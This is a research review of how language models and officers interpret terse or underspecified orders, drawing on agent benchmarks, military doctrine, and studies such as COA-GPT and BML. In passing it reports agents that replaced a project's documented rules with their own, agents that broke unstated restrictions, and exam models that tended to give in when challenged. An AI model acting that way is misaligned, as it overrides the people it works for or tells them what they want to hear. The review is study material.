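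Each task has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover by reading the project's files or running experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks when it received a complete specification, but in only 10.9% when it received the partial instruction. For the eight strongest models, the success rate was between 53 and 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction.

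Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, as in ToolTalk. GPT-5.6-Sol still met 48.8% of the individual requirements, down from 88.8%. The instructions also probably leave out more than most people would. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful additions from the project, but had to be told the rest.

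Many of the agents had the evidence but didn't use it. In an audit of 100 failures, 25 agents substituted their own rule for one the project documented. Another 21 ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. When a simulated user described the consequence of a failed attempt, such as a customer charged twice, the strongest models met the requirement on the next attempt only 45% of the time. They often fixed the reported case but still violated the rule behind it. The military equivalent would be a staff that hears "TRUCK THROUGH DECK", sends a recovery vehicle and leaves the rest of the convoy on the same route.

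#### Goals and restrictions

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested missing goals separately from missing restrictions. They prepared 48 computer tasks in seven versions and ran them with five models, each in four harnesses (a harness is the program that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls). The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when they had full information, but in only 12.5% when the instruction left out the goal.

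Leaving out the restrictions produced a different failure. The agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with full information, but none of the 2,880 runs counted as a success because every finished run had broken an unstated restriction. This resembles a subordinate who captures a bridge on time but damages it. However, the complete lack of successes suggests that agents could not have worked out many of these restrictions from the remaining information. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect of leaving out restrictions than of how well agents infer a purpose.

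The agents could have asked for the missing information, though nobody answered questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from the fully specified versions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. Assuming the runs with questions would have succeeded at the usual rate of 76.5%, agents asked in roughly a third of runs without a goal and about one in 25 without restrictions.

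An agent that isn't given a goal can't start, so it has a reason to ask. If it is missing only a restriction, it can start with no sign that anything was left out. The bridge order leaves out a restriction, so a reader can carry it out without thinking about the deck.

### Prompts that tell a model to consider the purpose

In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials, up from none, when told to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. Jo borrowed these steps from STAR, a method for preparing interview answers. When Jo instead told the model that the car was parked in the driveway, along with other details about its owner, it got only 6 of 20 right.

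How the model described the task in writing seems to have determined whether it answered correctly. In all 17 correct answers it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it described getting the person there. A similar instruction for the bridge order would have the model write down why the bridge is to be seized before it proposes a method.

But Jo tested only a question to which "drive" is the right answer, so the instruction could have worked by making the model favour driving in general. Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on the CORE-100 pairs, telling four models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, with a gain of just 0.041 for DeepSeek R1.

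Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's pA by 0.004 and its over-activation by 0.049, so its selectivity fell. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain in pA to a score already close to its maximum. But GPT-5.4 was still missing the requirement in 8.4% of its answers, nearly all of them on presence items, and the instruction fixed almost none of these. A more forceful prompt, which told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, raised its over-activation by 0.31 and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

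Listing conditions produced better results on the earlier benchmark, HOB. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. The gain appeared both where the hidden requirement applied and where it didn't, so extra caution can't explain it. HOB allows free answers, while CORE-100 forces a choice between two options, so the instruction to list conditions may help more when a model writes at length. The overall gain was misleading for Llama 4 Scout, whose score rose from 51.2% to 57.8% overall but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a hidden requirement.

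#### Inside a long prompt

An instruction that works alone may fail when a prompt contains many others. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the STAR instruction in a ten-line prompt, and the model correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials of a verification run. When Jo put the same instruction in the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview coach, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

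Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one exploratory trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by recommending driving. The main results only partly fit this explanation. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there, so late reasoning was not the only problem. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have distracted it from the question.

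This result comes from one question and one family of models, and nobody knows which of the 60 lines caused the problem. But a staff assistant would probably also work from a long prompt full of formatting rules, so its developers should test any such instruction inside that prompt.

#### Evidence, plans and plain statement

Liu and colleagues prompted agents either to treat the user's instruction as the complete specification or to treat it as evidence about what the task needed. On the first attempt, the strongest models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements with the second prompt. Because the first prompt ruled out inference, this difference overstates the gain over an ordinary prompt. Having the agent write a plan first didn't increase the number of tasks completed by any of the three models tested, and it reduced the number for two of them. The agents tended to stop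 exploring too early, and their plans left out the same requirements.

If the sender knows the requirement, stating it is more reliable. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout's pA rose from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-5.4's from 0.92 to 0.97. An irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. A commander's intent that ends "bridge open to traffic" likewise states the requirement for the officer.

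## Clipped grammar, abbreviations and military vocabulary

Over a busy radio net, a clause such as "bridge open to traffic" might arrive as "KEEP BR OPEN TFC". To understand it, the officer has to restore the missing words, expand BR and TFC, and know whether the army has given any of the other words a special meaning. A language model may do one of these tasks well and another badly.

### Missing grammar

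Linguists use the term ellipsis for leaving out words that the reader can restore. Text that does this throughout is called telegraphic. Some gaps are easy to fill. "SEIZE BRIDGE" lacks only an article, because a full English command would omit "you" as well. Other gaps leave the reader a real choice:

| Message | What is missing | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| REACHED BRIDGE 0545 | The subject | We reached it; the patrol reached it; the enemy reached it |
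| MOVE TANKS BRIDGE | A preposition | Move the tanks to the bridge, over it or away from it |
| BRIDGE CLEAR BY 0600 | A verb | The bridge will be clear by 0600 (a forecast); have it clear by 0600 (an order) |

Of the words that clipped orders leave out, articles such as "the" matter least. A missing preposition may send tanks the wrong way, and if the verb is missing, the reader can't tell whether he has been given a task.

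In the 1980s, the US Navy had large numbers of messages like these, and several research groups wrote programs to read them. One was PUNDIT, from the computer company Unisys, which processed reports of broken equipment aboard ships. Marcia Linebarger and colleagues, who described its treatment of fragments in 1988, regarded them as regular structures and not as mistakes. The program worked roughly like this:

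1. Its grammar accepted a few extra sentence types, such as one without a subject and one without a form of "be", and marked where the gap was.
2. Its entry for each verb listed the participants that the event must have. A repair needs someone to do it and something to repair, even if the sentence mentions neither.
3. It then searched for the missing participant in the earlier text and in its description of the equipment, much as it would look for what a pronoun refers to.

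Given "REACHED BRIDGE 0545. NO DAMAGE", such a program would look for someone who could reach a bridge and something that could be damaged. But its developers would first have had to write entries for bridges and infantry companies, because PUNDIT's entries covered things like air compressors.

In 1987, the Naval Ocean Systems Center brought together groups with such programs for the first Message Understanding Conference, where they worked on short reports of naval operations. Each group chose its own output format, and nobody scored the results formally. At the second conference, in 1989, every program had to fill in the same form, which had ten slots for details such as the type of event, the agent, the time and the place. To fill the agent slot, a program often had to recover a subject that the sender had left out. The form recorded what had happened, so a program could do well without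 inferring why it mattered.

Language models learn fragments from headlines, private notes and recipes ("Bake 20 minutes"), and they seem to handle them well. LLMLingua, published in 2023 by Huiqiang Jiang and colleagues at Microsoft, uses a small model to delete the most predictable words from a prompt before a larger model reads it. It shortened some prompts to a twentieth of their original length with little loss of accuracy. However, it made its deepest cuts in worked examples, which contain a lot of repetition, and spared the instruction and the question. The seven items of the bridge order contain nothing that could be cut. In the email-assistant tests described earlier, concise rewriting lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points, less than half the drop from indirect wording.

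Models may have more trouble when the missing material is unusual. Davide Testa, Emmanuele Chersoni and Alessandro Lenci showed in 2023 that models of that time gave higher probabilities to elliptical sentences about typical events than about odd ones, and that they were poor at recovering an omitted verb. In "Engineers repaired the road and the cooks the bridge," for example, the omitted verb is "repaired," so the cooks repaired the bridge, however unlikely that is. Those models are now old, but the same weakness would matter for orders, because an officer has to follow an order even when the task is unusual.

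#### Civilians write fragments too

Clipped instructions now appear outside the military too. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that people shared publicly in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for something, sentence fragments rose from 4.3% (42 of 977) to 9.0% (89 of 984), a statistically significant increase. The share of task requests that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%.

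Part of that fall comes from longer conversations, where a user can write "to English" if an earlier message has already asked for a translation. But the share of opening messages that named the action also fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now expect the system to work out what they want. They acknowledge that the change may also reflect who was using ChatGPT, since its audience had grown a great deal by 2025. In a preliminary look at prompt-engineering forums, they found technical users moving towards longer and more explicit prompts instead. The study also counted what people typed without testing whether ChatGPT understood it, so users may have been right to expect ChatGPT to work out what they wanted, or they may simply have become lazier.

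If developers train new models on such conversations, clipped text should become more familiar to them. But civilian fragments only partly resemble an order. A typical one, such as "to English", gives the material to be worked on without a verb, whereas "SEIZE BRIDGE" has a verb and little else. The study's categories don't fit the order well either. The study lists "Translate song" as an example of a fragment, but its annotation instructions would make it a direct command because it has an imperative verb. Direct commands, the closest civilian match to the bridge order, fell from 34.1% to 28.0% of requests.

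When a ChatGPT user leaves out a verb, the verb is usually a few lines further up, where the model can read it, but what a commander leaves out may be outside the text, on a map or in last night's briefing.

### Abbreviations

NLT causes little trouble because it has one common expansion in orders, "no later than". Other abbreviations have more than one, even in *Operational Terms*, the dictionary the US Army tells its units to use. There, ACA stands for both "airspace control authority", a commander, and "airspace coordination area", a block of air where friendly aircraft are reasonably safe from their own side's surface fires. ACO can mean an administrative contracting officer or an airspace control order.

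The surrounding words often make clear which meaning an abbreviation has. In "CLEAR FIRES WITH ACA", ACA must refer to the commander, and in "KEEP FIRES OUT OF ACA", it must refer to the area. But "SEND ACO" could be a request for a person or for a document, and a reader can't tell which from knowledge of English alone.

No published test appears to measure how often language models expand ambiguous military abbreviations correctly, and the available evidence is anecdotal. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, recall that T0, a small open model their Army research center used in a 2022 exercise, did poorly on text full of jargon. They also print an exchange about supplying an armored brigade, in which Zephyr 7B, a general-purpose model, took "Class III" supplies to be consumables and "Class V" to be repair parts. Class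 III is actually fuel and Class V is ammunition, so a unit that relied on the answer might have run out of ammunition. The researchers' own model got both classes right, but one exchange chosen by its developers doesn't show how often either model makes such mistakes.

The closest tested case is the shorthand doctors use in clinical notes, where "MS" can mean "multiple sclerosis" or "mental status". In 2022, Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues at Google took ordinary web pages, replaced phrases like these with their abbreviations, and trained a model to restore the full phrases. On several sets of clinical text, the model found and expanded abbreviations with an accuracy between 92.1% and 97.1%. In a direct comparison, it scored 97.6% and board-certified physicians scored 88.7%.

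Researchers could build a similar test from Army manuals by replacing "airspace coordination area" with ACA in thousands of sentences, since the right answer would be known for each. High scores would still be only moderate evidence that a model can interpret terse orders, because clinical notes and manuals surround each abbreviation with far more text than a radio message does.

Average accuracy can also hide important errors. Suppose ACA meant the area in 95 of every 100 messages. A model that always chose the area would score 95% but misread every message about the commander. An officer who is unsure can radio back "SAY AGAIN ACA", so a useful test would also give credit to a model that asks about an ambiguous abbreviation instead of expanding it.

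### Words with a fixed military meaning

"Seize" isn't an abbreviation and looks like ordinary English, so a reader may not notice that there is anything to decode. US Army doctrine has given technical definitions to 27 tactical tasks since 2023. Four of them could easily appear in front of "BRIDGE":

| Task verb | Core of the definition | Applied to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Seize | "takes possession of a designated area by using overwhelming force" | The unit attacks and takes the bridge, and the enemy can no longer place direct fire on it |
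| Secure | "prevents the enemy from damaging or destroying a force, facility, or geographical location" | The unit protects the bridge for a stated time, and need not stand on it to do so |
| Clear | "eliminates all enemy forces within an assigned area" | No enemy capable of organized resistance remains there |
| Neutralize | "renders the enemy incapable of interfering with an operation" | Enemy troops at the bridge can't interfere for a stated time, but may recover later |

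"Clear" has a second technical meaning, used by engineers, which is to remove an obstacle completely, usually when not under fire. "CLEAR BRIDGE" could therefore be an order to remove enemy soldiers or wrecked trucks.

#### "SEIZE BRIDGE" and "SECURE BRIDGE"

The difference between these two orders matters most if something damages the bridge. A unit told to secure it has failed if the enemy blows up the span, because its task was to prevent that. The definition of "seize" covers possession but not the bridge's condition, so a unit could wreck the deck while taking the bridge and still have seized it.

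An order to seize a bridge also doesn't require the unit to protect it from enemy artillery. Once a unit has seized an objective, the enemy can no longer hit it with direct fire, meaning fire from weapons aimed by someone who can see the target along the barrel. Securing it also requires the unit to stop observed indirect fire, such as shells directed by a spotter on a distant hill. If those shells destroy the bridge at 0615, the unit may have carried out "SEIZE BRIDGE NLT 0600" as written, but the brigade still can't cross.

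"SECURE BRIDGE" is also incomplete. Read literally, it covers only damage by the enemy, so the unit could crack the deck with its own tanks without violating the order. It also omits how long the bridge must stay secure, which the commander is supposed to specify. "BDE CROSSES 0630" implies both missing instructions, whichever verb he uses.

When the enemy holds a bridge, a commander's choice of "seize" over "secure" doesn't show that he is indifferent to damage. Only "seize" requires an attack, so a commander who needs one will choose that verb however much he cares about the deck. The RSA model would support the inference about damage if the two verbs were real alternatives, but here they aren't. A language model given both definitions but not the enemy's position could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the choice of verb.

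#### Whose definition?

One definition of "secure" that has circulated in the US Marine Corps is to gain possession of a position, "with or without force", and prevent its loss or destruction by the enemy. A Marine could therefore read "SECURE BRIDGE" as an order to attack, while a soldier using the Army's definition might expect the bridge to be in friendly hands already.

The Department of the Army prints Army, joint and NATO definitions side by side and updates its online dictionary every month. A model's training text is likely to contain both current and superseded definitions, often without showing which one a given headquarters uses. Putting the right definitions in the prompt would solve this, as long as somebody keeps them up to date.

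A model can also apply a glossary too broadly. In doctrine, to "fix" an enemy force is to prevent it from moving, but "FIX BRIDGE" is an order to repair a bridge. "FIX TRUCKS AT BRIDGE" could mean either, depending on whether the trucks are friendly or the enemy's. A model trained heavily on manuals might choose the technical sense where the sender meant the ordinary one, an error analogous to over-activation.

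#### Brevity codes

A brevity code is a word or short phrase that stands for a longer standard message on the radio. The codes save time and prevent misunderstanding. The US armed forces publish lists of them, and they aren't secret. An aircrew that calls "WINCHESTER" has no ordnance left. "TALLY" means the crew has seen a target or an enemy position, and "VISUAL" means it has seen a friendly position.

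A reader who has never seen "BDE" might guess "brigade" from the letters, but nothing in "WINCHESTER" suggests being out of ammunition. "VISUAL" is more dangerous because it makes sense as ordinary English. A model that takes "VISUAL AT BRIDGE" literally will infer that someone can see something there, but miss that what they see is friendly and should not be shelled.

### Tests of military knowledge

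Several groups have trained models on military text or tested them on its content. Ruiz and Sell did both. They collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and used them to train three versions of a model called TRACLM. For the third version, they used a larger model to turn the publications into about 500,000 question-answer pairs, then trained Mistral 7B on these and about 300,000 general ones.

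To measure the result, they built MilBench, a set of five multiple-choice tasks. One has 577 questions from West Point and Army staff college courses. The other four have 10,000 items each and test skills such as filling in a missing word or judging whether one sentence follows another. The table gives the percentage correct on three of the tasks.

| Model | Army course questions | Missing word | Next sentence |
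|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 | 69.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.3 | 76.6 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 75.1 | 59.5 |

TRACLM-v3 beat the standard instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B by about 9 points on the course questions, so the extra training probably taught it something. But Llama 3 8B, which had no special Army training, did slightly better, and on 577 questions a gap of 3 points could be chance. TRACLM-v3's clearest lead was in judging which sentence follows which. That may partly reflect familiarity with how Army documents are written, since the researchers trained it on doctrine and derived MilBench from doctrine and exams. All these models are several generations old.

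A more recent model comes from the company EdgeRunner AI. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's free gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites, so that soldiers could run it on their own computers without a network. They compared the trained model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Another language model marked the written answers against reference answers.

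The company claims parity with GPT-5. Across the four sets and three levels of reasoning effort, EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three comparisons and significantly worse in two. FitzGerald and colleagues call the other seven ties, but this means only that the differences were not statistically significant. On the 142 cyber questions, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which counts as a tie because the set is small.

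The firmest result in EdgeRunner 20B's favor is on the 5,000 general questions, where it made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting. The company keeps the questions secret for security reasons and publishes only error rates relative to GPT-5's. EdgeRunner 20B might therefore have gotten about 9.5% of the questions wrong to GPT-5's 10%, or about 38% to GPT-5's 40%, in which case neither model would be a safe guide to doctrine. Three of the four test sets also came from a version of the process that generated the training data. The researchers removed close matches between the test and training data, but both could still draw on the same manuals.

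#### An oral examination

Senior officers studying at the US Army War College take an oral exam after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how eight faculty members on three panels gave a version of this exam to four commercial models in February and March 2026. The project is called MilBench but is unrelated to the earlier project of that name. The examiners asked each model two or three of the standard questions aloud, followed up as they would with a student, and graded its integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The models received no course materials.

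All four models passed on their combined grades. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 on the college's 4.33-point scale, equivalent to an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, equivalent to a B-plus. However, students need at least a B in each category, and ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B-minus. The examiners also knew they were grading AI systems, which may have raised or lowered the grades.

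The follow-up questions exposed errors that a multiple-choice test could have missed. Gemini gave "multidomain operations" as the name of a joint concept when the correct answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement system as if it were still in use. A model that mixes up editions could also mix up their definitions of "secure". Boyce and colleagues observed that the models tended to give in when challenged, so an officer who misremembers a definition might find that his assistant agrees with him.

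#### Knowing a definition and using it

None of these tests checks whether a model would interpret the bridge order correctly. The War College questions are about strategy, which is decided several levels above a unit that has to take a bridge. The question sets are closer in subject, but a question such as "What does 'secure' mean?" identifies the word to define. Given "SECURE BRIDGE NLT 0600", the model has to identify that word without help, choose the sender's definition, work out what it requires with a spotter on the hill, and change its plan accordingly.

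Models often fail at that last step even when they have the knowledge, as they did with the kettle prices and the car wash. A model could also easily replace the doctrinal definition of "secure" with the ordinary one, much as some of Liu and colleagues' agents replaced documented project rules with their own.

A model that has never seen the Army's definition of "seize" might still protect the deck, because "BDE CROSSES 0630" gives it a reason to. Its plan would look the same as one from a model that knew every definition. To tell the two models apart, a tester could remove the order's second sentence, keep the map and the enemy spotter fixed, and change only "SEIZE" to "SECURE". A model that applies the definitions should then do something about the spotter under "SECURE", even if it ignores him under "SEIZE".

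## What has been tested on military orders

Officers who share a doctrine, a map and a commander still misjudge what the commander wants. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) provides the clearest measurement of this, from a test of 16 US Army company commanders on the intent of the battalion commanders they served under. The result is a human baseline for machines meant to act on intent.

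### How often officers match their commander

Four battalion commanders each received a brigade operation order. With their staffs, they turned it into battalion orders that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to their battalion commander. Each level had a week to complete its part.

An investigator read all the orders and wrote two reports for each battalion about events the plan didn't cover. In the first, a company could no longer carry out its mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the second, the company had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. For the bridge, the two reports might be "BRIDGE BLOWN" and "BRIDGE TAKEN 0430, NO ENEMY".

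Each battalion commander said how he expected his subordinates to respond, and the company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commanders watched the videos and accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53%). Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those, leaving 11 (34%). In three of the six, the company commander had stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the situation. In the other three, the company commander had chosen something substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

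Anyone scoring a model's answers must also choose between the looser and the stricter count, since a model may spare the bridge only because it overlooked the artillery.

The 34% is imprecise because the study had so few officers. Even if all 32 responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 52%, and two responses from the same man are not independent. The other 66% were not necessarily blunders, because the standard was what one battalion commander had in mind, and two competent officers can solve the same problem differently. A better comparison would be how often a second battalion commander, given the same order, makes the same choice as the first. The former battalion commanders who watched the videos as neutral observers would have been suitable for this, but the study used them for commentary.

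The videos also suggest why the officers differed. Those who matched their commander first established where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to his statement of intent, and noted that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who didn't match him generally didn't mention the intent. Some planned a move they had no time to finish, and a few refused to act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned mission after an event in a neighbouring area had put the larger goal at risk. In some cases the two levels of command disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months. Those who had worked for them longer did no better, though with 16 officers the study could have detected only a large effect.

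These officers had days to study full operation orders that stated the purpose, not terse ones. A terse order gives the reader less information, but a long one can bury the purpose. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at the Army's training center at Fort Irwin wrote a long statement that consisted mostly of instructions about method. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander replied that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force would not get through. Like "BDE CROSSES 0630", that reply told the battalion what depended on its mission.

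### Turning a paragraph into a form

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with a language model as the company commander, or to have given a machine a terse order of a few words and checked how it interpreted them. Hepworth and colleagues judge whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command. For commander's intent, their informed but untested opinion is "Yes and No", because so much depends on the machine's role and the people around it. In the existing experiments, the machine gets a paragraph or more, and the sender has usually stated what he wants to achieve.

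The only direct comparison with human readers, *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023), used the board game Risk. Its 230 participants, recruited online, placed 14 troops on a map where two opponents had already placed theirs. They then rated six goals, such as "maximize battles", from −100 to 100, and picked up to eight constraints, such as having to keep troops on a certain continent. Finally, they described their strategy in their own words, using 99 words on average.

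The researchers trained a small language model on about 1,000 of these descriptions. Given a new description and the player's troop positions, the model had to reproduce the form the player had filled in, placing each goal in one of five bands and choosing the constraints from a list of 190. The researchers compared the model with 114 other people and with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 30 descriptions the model had not seen. The people and ChatGPT each got instructions and one worked example.

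| Reader | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model's lead over people is statistically significant, but the model had also learned how players tend to use the rating scale. Two players equally keen on battles might rate that goal at 30 and 70. The model had seen hundreds of completed forms, while the people had seen a single example and had to guess how players used the scale. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that such differences between players made the goals hard to predict.

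The set-up helped the model in other ways too. All the maps came from a pool of 15, so the model had probably met the test maps in training. The constraint score is always out of eight, although players could choose fewer than eight constraints, so some of the credit probably comes from correctly leaving slots empty. The researchers also acknowledge that players may have repeated the form's wording, because they wrote their descriptions after completing it. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to fill in one particular form from long descriptions in which the writers explain themselves, but not that it could interpret "HOLD RED". It also provides little evidence about officers, since none took part.

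### Orders in a fixed grammar

The sender can also fill in the form. Around 2001, US Army simulation specialists began developing Battle Management Language (BML), a family of formal languages for orders. Until then, a person had to read each written order and retype it as commands for the simulated units. An international standards body for simulation published a coalition version in 2014 and later merged it into a broader standard called C2SIM.

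In the grammar that Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb designed for BML in 2006, each task starts with a verb from a fixed list. Set fields follow for who gives the order, who carries it out, what it affects, where, when and why, and each task has a label so that other tasks can refer to it. With invented unit names and in simplified form, the bridge order would look something like this:

| Field | Task 1 | Task 2 |
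|---|---|---|
| Verb | Seize | Cross |
| Ordered by | Battalion headquarters | Brigade headquarters |
| Carried out by | A Company | 3rd Brigade |
| Object | Bridge 7 | River, at Bridge 7 |
| Time | Complete no later than 0600 | Start at 0630 |
| Why | To enable Task 2 | (in the operation order) |

Most of what the officer had to infer is now explicit. The message is plainly an order, it names the unit and the bridge, and the "why" field connects the two tasks. Software can check the order before anyone sends it, for example by rejecting a crossing that starts before the seizure is due to finish.

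Somebody has to fill in every field, which is more practical at a planning desk than over the radio under fire. The sender can express only what the fields and the verb list allow. Schade and Hieb later extended the grammar to cover the commander's intent, including the end state, but a sender with a new kind of concern still has to fit it to the existing vocabulary.

BML removes the ambiguity in what the sender wrote, but it doesn't add requirements he never thought of. For example, a program can infer from "to enable Task 2" that the crossing depends on the seizure, but not that the crossing needs a bridge that can carry tanks. It can infer that only if someone has listed the preconditions of a crossing, as Perrault and Allen had to do for their railway clerk.

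A language model could translate terse orders into BML so the sender wouldn't have to fill in the form. But the model would have to fill every field, so it might turn "BRIDGE" into "Bridge 7" even when the order and its context don't show which bridge the commander meant. The form would look just as precise as if they did. The translator would therefore need a way to mark a field as unknown, and a test should check how often it does so when the information is missing.

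### Checking the reading with a back brief

A Dutch project let the commander write freely and checked the machine's understanding afterwards. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, built a tool that picks out the relevant information from a written intent and shows the commander, partly in pictures, what it has understood. (The article first appeared online in 2022, so the tool predates today's chat models.)

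The tool also turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness, a number that a simulator could use to rank plans by how well they serve the commander's aims. At present, someone has to program those aims by hand. Schadd and colleagues proposed a separate metric for how well a tool has interpreted an intent. Both numbers are necessary because a tool that misinterpreted the intent could still rank plans consistently, but by the wrong standard.

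Platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade, a Dutch air-assault formation, then tried the tool. The abstract gives no score on the metric, but reports that the commanders were "positively surprised" by how much the tool understood and liked seeing its interpretation. Their surprise depends on what they expected, so it is better evidence that officers would use such a tool than that the tool interprets text accurately. The task was also easier in one respect than reading a terse order, because a statement of intent is written to state the purpose, so the tool had to find the purpose in the text rather than infer it.

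Soldiers call it a back brief when the reader of an order explains it back to the sender. In US Army doctrine, however, the immediate restatement is a confirmation brief, and a "backbrief" is a later session in which subordinates explain how they intend to carry out the mission.

A model could restate the order perfectly as "TAKE BRIDGE BY 0600 SO BDE CAN CROSS" and still plan to shell the bridge. If it had to describe its method, the commander would read "ARTY ON BRIDGE 0530, ASSAULT 0545" and see the problem at once.

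All the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had briefed their orders back to the battalion commander, but most of their responses still failed to match his intent when something unforeseen happened. A back brief covers the plan both men have in mind, while intent becomes important when that plan fails. A commander who wants to know how a model interprets his purpose should therefore also ask what it would do if, for example, it found the deck cracked. This is easier with a model than with a subordinate, because a model can answer fifty such questions before the operation starts.

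### Plans judged by who wins

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) is the best-known attempt to have a language model write the plan itself. A course of action, or COA, is one possible way to accomplish a mission, and staffs normally develop several for the commander to choose from. Goecks and Waytowich, who work at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave versions of GPT-4 short extracts from doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit. The model returned a plan that gave each friendly unit one command, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy unit. The researchers then ran the plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II.

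The mission resembles the bridge order but leaves less to infer. The model's 40-word instructions were to move the force across a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective at given coordinates. They didn't include the reason for seizing the objective, but nothing in the game depended on that reason.

A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. With text input alone and no human advice, the model's plans scored higher on average than those of earlier systems trained on many thousands of simulated battles of the scenario. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version scored within 3.4% of a human expert.

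Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 simulations of each version, but these came from only five plans, and they note that the game is mostly deterministic. With so few plans, a 3.4% difference could easily be chance.

The paper concludes that the plans were closely aligned with the commander's intent, but the experiment measured only how the battle went. The human feedback was the same two instructions every time, whatever plan the model had produced. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the second specified which unit should control a certain bridge and where the rest should go. Following them showed that the model could obey specific corrections, which is useful but doesn't require inferring their purpose.

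*COA-GPT* scored well but lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each unit kept its first command until the end, while the expert and the other systems could give new ones throughout. The scoring rule treats one friendly unit lost for one enemy unit destroyed as an even trade. A commander who needed his force intact for the next day's battle would not accept that trade, and his intent would probably have mentioned the need to preserve the force. The condition of the four bridges didn't affect the score.

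### Finding tasks that the order doesn't mention

Much of what a reader has to infer from a terse order is what military planners call implied tasks. During mission analysis, a stage of planning, a staff lists the specified tasks, which the order states, and the implied tasks, which the unit has to perform to carry out the specified ones. The staff then picks out the essential tasks, without which the mission fails. In the bridge example, the specified task is to seize the bridge, and the implied tasks include removing demolition charges and clearing the road.

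Park and colleagues propose having a language model extract the specified tasks, implied tasks and purpose from a five-paragraph operation order. In their worked example, the specified task is to secure an objective, the purpose is to let follow-on forces manoeuvre, and the implied task is to secure a route to the objective. They consider mission analysis the stage that needs the most precision because every later stage builds on it. The paper presents a system design, and the example illustrates the design but does not test it.

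The purpose in this example comes from an order that has a place for it. The example also uses "secure" for the objective in one row and "seizure" in another. The paper comes from South Korea, so this may just be loose translation. But in US Army usage, "secure" and "seize" are different tasks, and a model trained on examples like this could learn to treat them as the same.

*MA-Bench*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests mission analysis. It gives a planning system a packet of documents that includes the higher headquarters' order, intelligence, the forces available and the commander's initial guidance. The system has to produce the three lists of tasks, the limits on the operation, the facts and assumptions behind the plan, the questions the commander still needs answered, the risks, and a one-sentence restatement of the mission.

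No single answer is correct, so the benchmark relies on expert judgement of what a good analysis contains. Presenting an assumption as a fact also counts as an error. For example, the officer at the bridge assumes that the bridge is still standing. If his staff records this as a fact, nobody will send a patrol to check.

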